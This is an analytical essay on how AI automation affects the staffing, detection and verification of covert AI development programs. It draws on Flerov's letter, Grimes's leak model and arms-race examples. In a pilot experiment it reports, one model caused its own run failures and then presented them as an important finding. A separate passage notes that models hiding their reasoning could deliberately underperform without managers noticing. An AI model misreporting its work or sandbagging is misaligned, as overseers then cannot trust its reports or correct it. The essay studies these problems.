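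A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot simply take over an employee's next three or four days of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the people whose work set its benchmark times to new hires or freelancers, who don't know the project, and adds that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

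The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They argue that this effect is much larger than that of making each employee 1.7 times as productive, presumably because progress also depends on computing power. If they are right, a program could maintain the old pace with fewer than 59% of the people it once needed, but it could not make the same cut and keep up with Anthropic.

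To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A covert program elsewhere would have to work out for itself how to get similar gains.

### What models still do badly

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could do its staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand against that standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a program could not safely rely on them to judge one another's results.

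An earlier round of the same tests shows why a person still has to check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A researcher at an open laboratory might catch such a mistake in review, or a reader might catch it later, but a covert program would have only its own staff to catch it.

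METR found similar weaknesses in its newer tests. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong and colleagues likewise found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments a team could run.

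### How the headcount falls

A simple calculation shows how automation changes the number of recruits. Suppose that a program has a fixed amount of research to do, which would take 500 people without AI. AI does a share *a* of it, and people do the rest. People also check the AI's work, which takes a fraction *c* of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. The number of people required is then:

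500 × [(1 − *a*) + *c* × *a*]

If AI does 80% of the research, and checking its work takes 5% of the time people would have needed to do that work, the program needs 100 people to do the remaining 20% and another 20 to check the AI's work. The table rounds up to whole people.

| Share of research done by AI | People needed, no checking | Checking takes 5% of the original time | Checking takes 20% of the original time |
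|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 50% | 250 | 263 | 300 |
| 80% | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| 90% | 50 | 73 | 140 |
| 95% | 25 | 49 | 120 |
| 99% | 5 | 30 | 104 |

At high levels of automation, most of the human work is checking what the AI has done. Going from 90% to 99% automation cuts the staff needed by 43 people if checking is quick. If checking is slow, the staff is much larger and the cut is only 36. Better ways to verify an AI's work could then reduce a covert program's staff more than AIs that are better at research would.

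The calculation is for a fixed amount of research. If rivals use AI to double their pace and the program has to match them, every figure in the table doubles. The human share of the work also limits the program's speed. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter noted that if half of the work is not coding and does not speed up, even instant coding can at most double output.

Automation would make it much easier to find enough willing people. A program of 500 would need about 30% of the nearly 1,700 people at the top companies estimated earlier to be willing to forgo publishing without extra pay, while a program of 120 would need 7%. A smaller program could also pay each person more. With the money needed to pay 500 people an extra $1 million each per year, it could pay 120 people more than $4 million extra each.

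But the people who remained would have to set the program's direction and judge its results. If Stern's assumption about ability holds in AI, the researchers who do this best may also be the ones who most want public credit. Suppose that only 300 people in the world could do this work well and a tenth of them would accept a publication ban. The program could then hire 30, a quarter of the 120 it needed. Automation might therefore reduce the number of people a covert program needs but make each position harder to fill.

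That difficulty would largely disappear if AI could also set directions and judge results. Lifland and colleagues define a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best team in the world. They expect this in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A covert program would still need technicians and guards, who seldom expect to publish.

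### Chips and models in place of recruits

An AI system doesn't need a salary, public credit or appeals to patriotism, and a program that has such a system can run as many copies as its chips allow. Managers would still need to know whether the copies were doing their work honestly. If a model concealed its reasoning, as some unreleased models reportedly do, managers could not tell whether a poor result came from a bad idea or from the model deliberately underperforming.

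The more AI systems do, the more a program depends on chips, both to run them and to test what they propose. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that bans on shipments of advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labour has already produced about a twofold speed-up without running into a shortage of computing, but thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. A model that chose experiments better than people do would make such a shortage less serious. If it reached the same results with half as much computing, the program would need only half as many chips for its experiments.

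Large numbers of chips also need a lot of power. Barnett projects 1,000 H100s for the median innovation in 2028 and says companies trained frontier models in 2025 on 10 to 100 times as much hardware, which implies 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Each H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would use up to 70 megawatts before cooling. A government could supply that power much more easily than a small company.

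Access to strong models may be harder to arrange, because the companies that have the best ones don't sell them. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that these companies also run their AI systems with vastly more computing than outsiders can use. A program that started behind could download an open model, but a weaker model would leave more of the research to people. It could rent a better one, though the supplier might notice what the program was working on. It could also steal one. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

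A secret team inside a leading AI company would have none of these problems. It could use the company's best internal models and might need only a few dozen people to direct them. A government that started without a leading company's help would have to recruit hundreds of researchers to build its first strong model. It would not yet have AI systems to replace them, so it would be fully exposed to their preference for publishing.

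## Detecting a covert program from its people and missing papers

When a government recruits hundreds of researchers for a secret program, they disappear from public view, and a rival may notice their absence. In the best-known case, a Soviet physicist concluded from American journals that the United States was probably building an atomic bomb.

### Flerov's letter to Stalin

Georgy Flerov knew what research to look for because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he trained as an air force engineer but kept looking for new work on uranium. He found that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own nuclear research, according to a 1995 review of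 Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Gregory Breit's censorship had kept American results from foreign readers, but it also alerted at least one of them to the project.

The silence that met Flerov's own discovery was another clue. The *Physical Review* had published it in 1940, and American physicists should have been eager to follow it up. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, later recalled that the "complete lack of any American response" helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under development, according to a post by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books.

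The passage of the letter quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* is about the danger of delay rather than the journals. Flerov warned that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the Soviet work. Stalin may never have seen the letter. Flerov had also written to Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. According to *ФТИ и первые шаги к атомной бомбе* (Dyakov, 2013), a history of Flerov's institute, another of his letters reached Sergei Kaftanov, the official in charge of wartime science. Kaftanov understood the subject because he had once visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered.

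Soviet spies had already reported much of this. By October 1941 they had obtained a report in which Britain's MAUD Committee judged an atomic bomb feasible. Their source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge spies. The Soviet government made its first decisions about uranium in May 1942, and in June a commission recalled Flerov and other physicists from the army. On 28 September the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). The timing suggests that somebody listened to Flerov, but he may have made little difference, since the spies' reports were earlier and far more detailed.

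The missing papers could still have helped check the spies' reports. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Beria suspected that the reports of Western atomic research were a trick to lure the Soviet Union into a costly dead end. Forging a few documents is easy, but to support the trick, the Americans would also have had to persuade their physicists to stop publishing.

Flerov's reasoning would have misled an American who applied it to the Soviet Union in late 1941. Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton had sent a journal the second part of a review of fission research, which included a correct estimate of how much uranium a bomb needed. The second part did not appear until 1983. An observer who noticed that it was missing might have suspected a secret bomb project, but the German invasion had almost halted Soviet nuclear research.

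### How silence loses its value

Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear programs into weapons programs, systematically collects and analyses scientific papers. Its analysts can compare these papers with what a government has declared. If physicists at a university published work on enriching uranium and their government had declared no such work, inspectors would have reason to ask questions.

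Open-source monitoring means watching a rival through public material such as papers, patents, job advertisements and staff profiles. Scher thinks the IAEA's practice of it would transfer easily to AI, but expects it to catch mainly people who break the rules openly, for example by publishing banned research out of conviction. A covert program would avoid publishing such papers, so an observer would have to look for missing ones, as Flerov did.

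Whether missing papers reveal anything depends on the base rate, which is how often researchers outside a covert program also stop publishing. Suppose that 20,000 researchers can do frontier AI work and 500 of them join a secret program. All figures in this example are illustrative. Of the 500, 475 (95%) stop publishing, and the other 25 publish papers on harmless subjects as cover.

If 2% of the 19,500 researchers outside the program (390 people) also stop publishing because they retire or change careers, an observer sees 865 silent researchers, 55% of whom are in the program. But if AI companies have stopped most publication and 40% of the outsiders (7,800 people) go silent, the program's members make up only about 6% of the 8,275 silent researchers.

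The general formula is:

share of silent researchers in the program = *s* × *f* / [*s* × *f* + *b* × (1 − *f*)]

Here *f* is the share of all researchers who join the program, *s* is the share of its members who go silent, and *b* is the base rate. The table applies the formula to the program of 500 and to one of 120, the size calculated earlier for a program in which AI does 80% of the research.

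| Outsiders who stop publishing | Silent researchers, program of 500 | Share of them in the program of 500 | Share in a program of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 865 | 55% | 22% |
| 10% | 2,425 | 20% | 5% |
| 20% | 4,375 | 11% | 3% |
| 40% | 8,275 | 6% | 1% |

Programs can be small even without automation. In 1944 the Soviet Union's main nuclear laboratory had only about 100 people, including support staff, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues.

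An observer could also track the total number of silent researchers instead of individuals. At a base rate of 2%, the program of 500 raises that total from 400 to 865, which is hard to miss. At 40%, it raises the total from 8,000 to 8,275, and a policy change at one large company could easily account for that increase.

Flerov had the advantage of a low base rate of silence, because physicists had been publishing on fission as fast as they could before those across an entire country stopped. Even then, some of the physicists who stopped publishing were working on radar. In frontier AI the base rate is probably already much higher than 2%, because the companies keep most of their training methods secret. DeepMind delays some papers by six months, so an observer must also wait longer before treating a gap in publication as suspicious.

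A treaty against frontier AI research would weaken the method further, since researchers who obeyed it would also stop publishing on the banned subjects. The base rate of silence on those subjects would approach 100%, so silence would not help identify a covert program. A new paper on a banned subject would be suspicious instead.

### Other signs and how to combine them

The table lists some public traces that researchers leave besides papers, along with innocent explanations that an observer would have to rule out.

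| Sign | Why a covert program might cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual hiring | It needs rare specialists and may recruit through a public partner | An ordinary expansion or a new company |
| Several specialists move to one place | Secret work often needs a guarded site | A new office or data centre |
| An inventor's patents stop | A patent publishes the invention | The employer prefers trade secrets |
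| Researchers disappear from conferences | Managers fear careless talk or recruitment by rivals | Travel rules, visas or cost |
| Staff profiles become vague or vanish | Members cannot name their employer | Privacy, or fear of harassment |

Each sign also appears at its own rate when there is no covert program. For example, China's travel controls have made conference absences less informative, because they also stop researchers who publish openly from attending. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so researchers might have been in a secret program for a year and a half before an observer noticed that no new applications were appearing.

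Two weak signs together can be much stronger than either alone. Suppose 40% of the outsiders have gone silent, and the observer also knows who has moved to a particular region. If 60% of the program's silent members moved there and only 2% of the silent outsiders did, 285 program members and 156 outsiders show both signs. About 65% of these 441 people are in the program, compared with 6% of all silent researchers.

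The improvement depends on the outsiders having few reasons to move. If an AI company opened a large office in the same region and 20% of the silent outsiders moved there, the share would fall to about 15%. An observer who knew about the new office could exclude its staff, so ordinary company news would be as useful as intelligence about the secret program.

*On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a declassified CIA history by Lowenhaupt, describes how traces of German scientists working for the Soviet Union, combined with other scraps of information, helped reveal something about the early Soviet atomic program. The Soviets were looking for German scientists too. A 1945 Soviet mission to Germany, which included Flerov, studied the German bomb project and found that the British were holding ten leading scientists at Farm Hall, a house in England. Well-known specialists like these are easier to trace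 than recent graduates, who have so little public record that its ending is hard to notice. A covert AI program could make itself harder to find by hiring young people, but it would have less experience to draw on.

Outsiders can know that a program exists without knowing how far it has got. American estimates in the late 1940s of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied widely, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. The United States learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, because it had just finished a system for detecting nuclear explosions at long range. The Soviet government said nothing about the test until President Truman announced it three weeks later. Training a powerful AI model produces no explosion, so outsiders have no equivalent way to learn that a laboratory has succeeded.

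### How soon somebody talks

A member of the program might also reveal it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a simple model of how quickly this happens. He wanted to show that enormous hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could not stay hidden for long, but the same arithmetic applies to any secret that many people keep. For a constant number of people, the formula is:

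L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the chance that somebody has exposed the secret within t years. N is the number of people who know it, and p is the chance that each of them exposes it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. φ is the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a given year.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: NSA's internet surveillance program PRISM, the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out. PRISM stayed secret for about six years, and he counted all of NSA's roughly 30,000 staff as people who knew. This gave p = 0.00000409, or about four exposures a year for every million people who know. He used this estimate, the lowest of the three, to be generous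 to conspirators. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave a rate 60 times as high.

| People who know | Chance of exposure within five years, lowest rate | Chance within five years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

A program of 1,000 people has between a 2% and a 66% chance of exposure, depending on which of Grimes's cases it resembles. But under the model, automation should help a covert program keep its secret, because fewer people would know it.

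Five weeks after publication, Grimes corrected an error that affected groups whose size changes. The original curves for such groups could fall over time, but the chance that a secret has *ever* come out can't fall, because nobody can take back a disclosure. In one example, with 5,000 people who gradually died of old age, the chance of exposure peaked at 38% after 29 years and then fell. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaces tφ with the sum of the yearly risks over the whole period, so the curves now only rise. The error doesn't affect the figures in the table, which assume a constant number of people.

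The correction leaves a smaller flaw in the constant-number formula. Grimes uses φ, which can never exceed 1, as the expected number of exposures per year, so that number can't rise above one however many people know. Calculating the chance of exposure from the product of each person's chance of keeping quiet over the five years gives 87% for 100,000 people, not 81%. For 1,000 people the two methods agree.

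The input values are a bigger weakness. One reader called them "completely unsupportable" in a comment on PLOS ONE's website (2016). Very few of the NSA's staff can have known about PRISM. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be 30 times as high. But all three cases are secrets that somebody exposed. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique of Grimes's study, points out that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. If many similar secrets are still safe, even Grimes's lowest rate could be too high.

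Grimes also assumes that people expose secrets independently, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* keeps this assumption. But members of one program share the same managers, security rules and grievances. Suppose a program of 100,000 people is equally likely to be so loyal and well guarded that nobody ever talks, or so unhappy that everyone is twice as likely to talk as Grimes assumed. The average rate is unchanged, but the chance of exposure within five years drops from 81% to 47%. Shared grievances can also make one disclosure lead to several. For example, the people who told Axios about Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models probably did not all decide to talk independently.

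### Defectors and atomic spies

The Soviet biological weapons program lasted longer than Grimes's model would predict. It expanded in the early 1970s, although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons, and at its height it employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they knew little about the program's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described the program in more detail.

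At Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret shared by 30,000 people has an 82% chance of coming out within 15 years. With 60,000 people, the chance is 96%. The program kept most of its secrets for about that long, which is unlikely but possible if the model is right. Many employees probably knew only their own part of the work, and those who knew more could seldom reach anyone abroad. Pasechnik defected during a business trip to France that stricter exit controls would have prevented.

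The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the American public until August 1945, but not from the Soviet government. Spies inside the project supplied it with information for several years without being detected, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues. In September 1944 Kurchatov reported that he had spent a month studying some 3,000 pages of new material. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Khariton's team still had to check everything because they could not be sure the information was reliable. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute Kurchatov founded, estimate that the spies saved the Soviet program about a year.

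Grimes's model leaves out spies like Fuchs, because it counts only disclosures that end the secret. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, and by Holloway's account he had passed on more about the hydrogen bomb than he admitted. A covert AI program might therefore leak to its main rival long before the public hears of it. The wish to publish does not explain such leaks, since a spy gives up public credit for both the research and the leak.

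### What inspectors could ask of people

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements also rely on people who know about secret work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to describe six ways of checking large-scale AI development. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices that inspectors attach to the chips. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think countries could start using these three soonest, since whistleblowers need no new technology, but say it is unclear how effective any of them are. They list public information and satellite images only as less robust supplements, so inspectors could at most use missing papers to decide where to look.

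They write that a whistleblower program's success depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects from companies, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government program might never pay a penalty, so the money for informants would have to come from elsewhere. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which is probably more useful against a government. Employees who can travel may otherwise stay silent to protect relatives at home.

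Interviews with researchers have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the facilities they visit. But a researcher in a secret program would have to lie only a few times, and inspectors have no reliable way to detect the lies. The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these work for screening. Even a test that was right 90% of the time would flag mostly innocent people. If inspectors used it on all 20,000 researchers in the example, it would flag 450 of the program's 500 members and 1,950 people outside the program.

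Sting operations might do more to hinder recruitment than to catch recruiters. In Scher's version, undercover officers offer researchers jobs in a fake secret program to find out who would accept. A researcher who knows about such stings has to consider that any secret job offer may be a trap, and could turn down a genuine one, even with excellent pay and a large computer. The real program would then be short of recruits for a reason unrelated to publishing.

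Secret data centres are probably the hardest problem for inspectors, who cannot use monitoring devices until they know where the chips are. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones. Scher considers AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs because only its data centres and chips have a notable physical presence. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster as small as eight H100 chips. The larger clusters that researchers need to test ideas at scale are more visible, but they may look like ordinary data centres from outside.

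The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives countries the right to demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever used it. A similar right for AI would help only if somebody could name a site to inspect, and tracking people might be the best way to find one. An observer who found that forty chip engineers had stopped publishing and moved to the same small town would have a much smaller area to search.

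Automation makes this approach less useful over time. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people, though he expects fewer legal and ethical objections to monitoring them closely. A program that replaced most of its researchers with AI would have fewer people who could defect or fail an interview, but it would depend more on chips.

### Whether knowing more calms a race

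A government that discovers a rival's secret program may respond by speeding up its own. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, the Soviet leadership had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. Spies' reports in 1941 changed that view, and Kurchatov eventually got his laboratory. Holloway cites evidence that intelligence from the United States also first aroused Soviet interest in a hydrogen bomb, and that Fuchs's reports and the later American tests made the effort more urgent.

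The United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program until the test of August 1953, and this ignorance sped up the American side of the race. When Truman was deciding in January 1950 whether to develop the weapon, its supporters argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead, and they prevailed. After Fuchs confessed, they added that his information could have given the Soviets a head start. Hans Bethe replied in 1952 that the early American ideas Fuchs knew about were wrong and would have led Soviet physicists to the same failure. Soviet records later supported Bethe, showing that a Soviet team worked without success on the early American concept until 1954. If Washington had known of these difficulties in 1952, Bethe's argument would have been much stronger, although officials might have continued for other reasons.

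Formal models also suggest that information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

A simpler invented example shows how information about a rival can raise or lower the risk of disaster. A company leads a race, cares only about winning without a disaster, and must decide whether to spend a year testing its system. Without the tests, the system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster; with them, it has a 10% chance. If the rival is more than a year behind, the company wins whether or not it tests. If the rival is closer, the company will lose if it stops to test, and the rival's system will have a 10% chance of causing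 a disaster.

A company that knows its rival is far behind will test, because testing raises its chance of getting what it wants from 60% to 90%. If it knows the rival is close, it will skip the tests, because testing means certain defeat. If it doesn't know, it will test only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the rival is far behind.

| Chance that the rival is far behind | What the company does without better information | Risk of disaster | Average risk if it learns the truth |
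|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Skips the tests | 40% | 25% |
| 80% | Runs the tests | 10% | 16% |

Reliable information about the rival makes the anxious company safer, because in half of cases it learns that it has time to test. The confident company becomes more dangerous with the same information, because it stops testing when it learns that the rival is close, which happens in one case in five.

Missing papers would be less helpful because they might show that a rival has a program without showing how far it has got. Suppose the confident company notices that dozens of its rival's best researchers have stopped publishing, and now thinks there is only a 50% chance that the rival is far behind. It would skip the tests, raising the risk of disaster from 10% to 40%, even if the researchers had just joined a company that does not publish.
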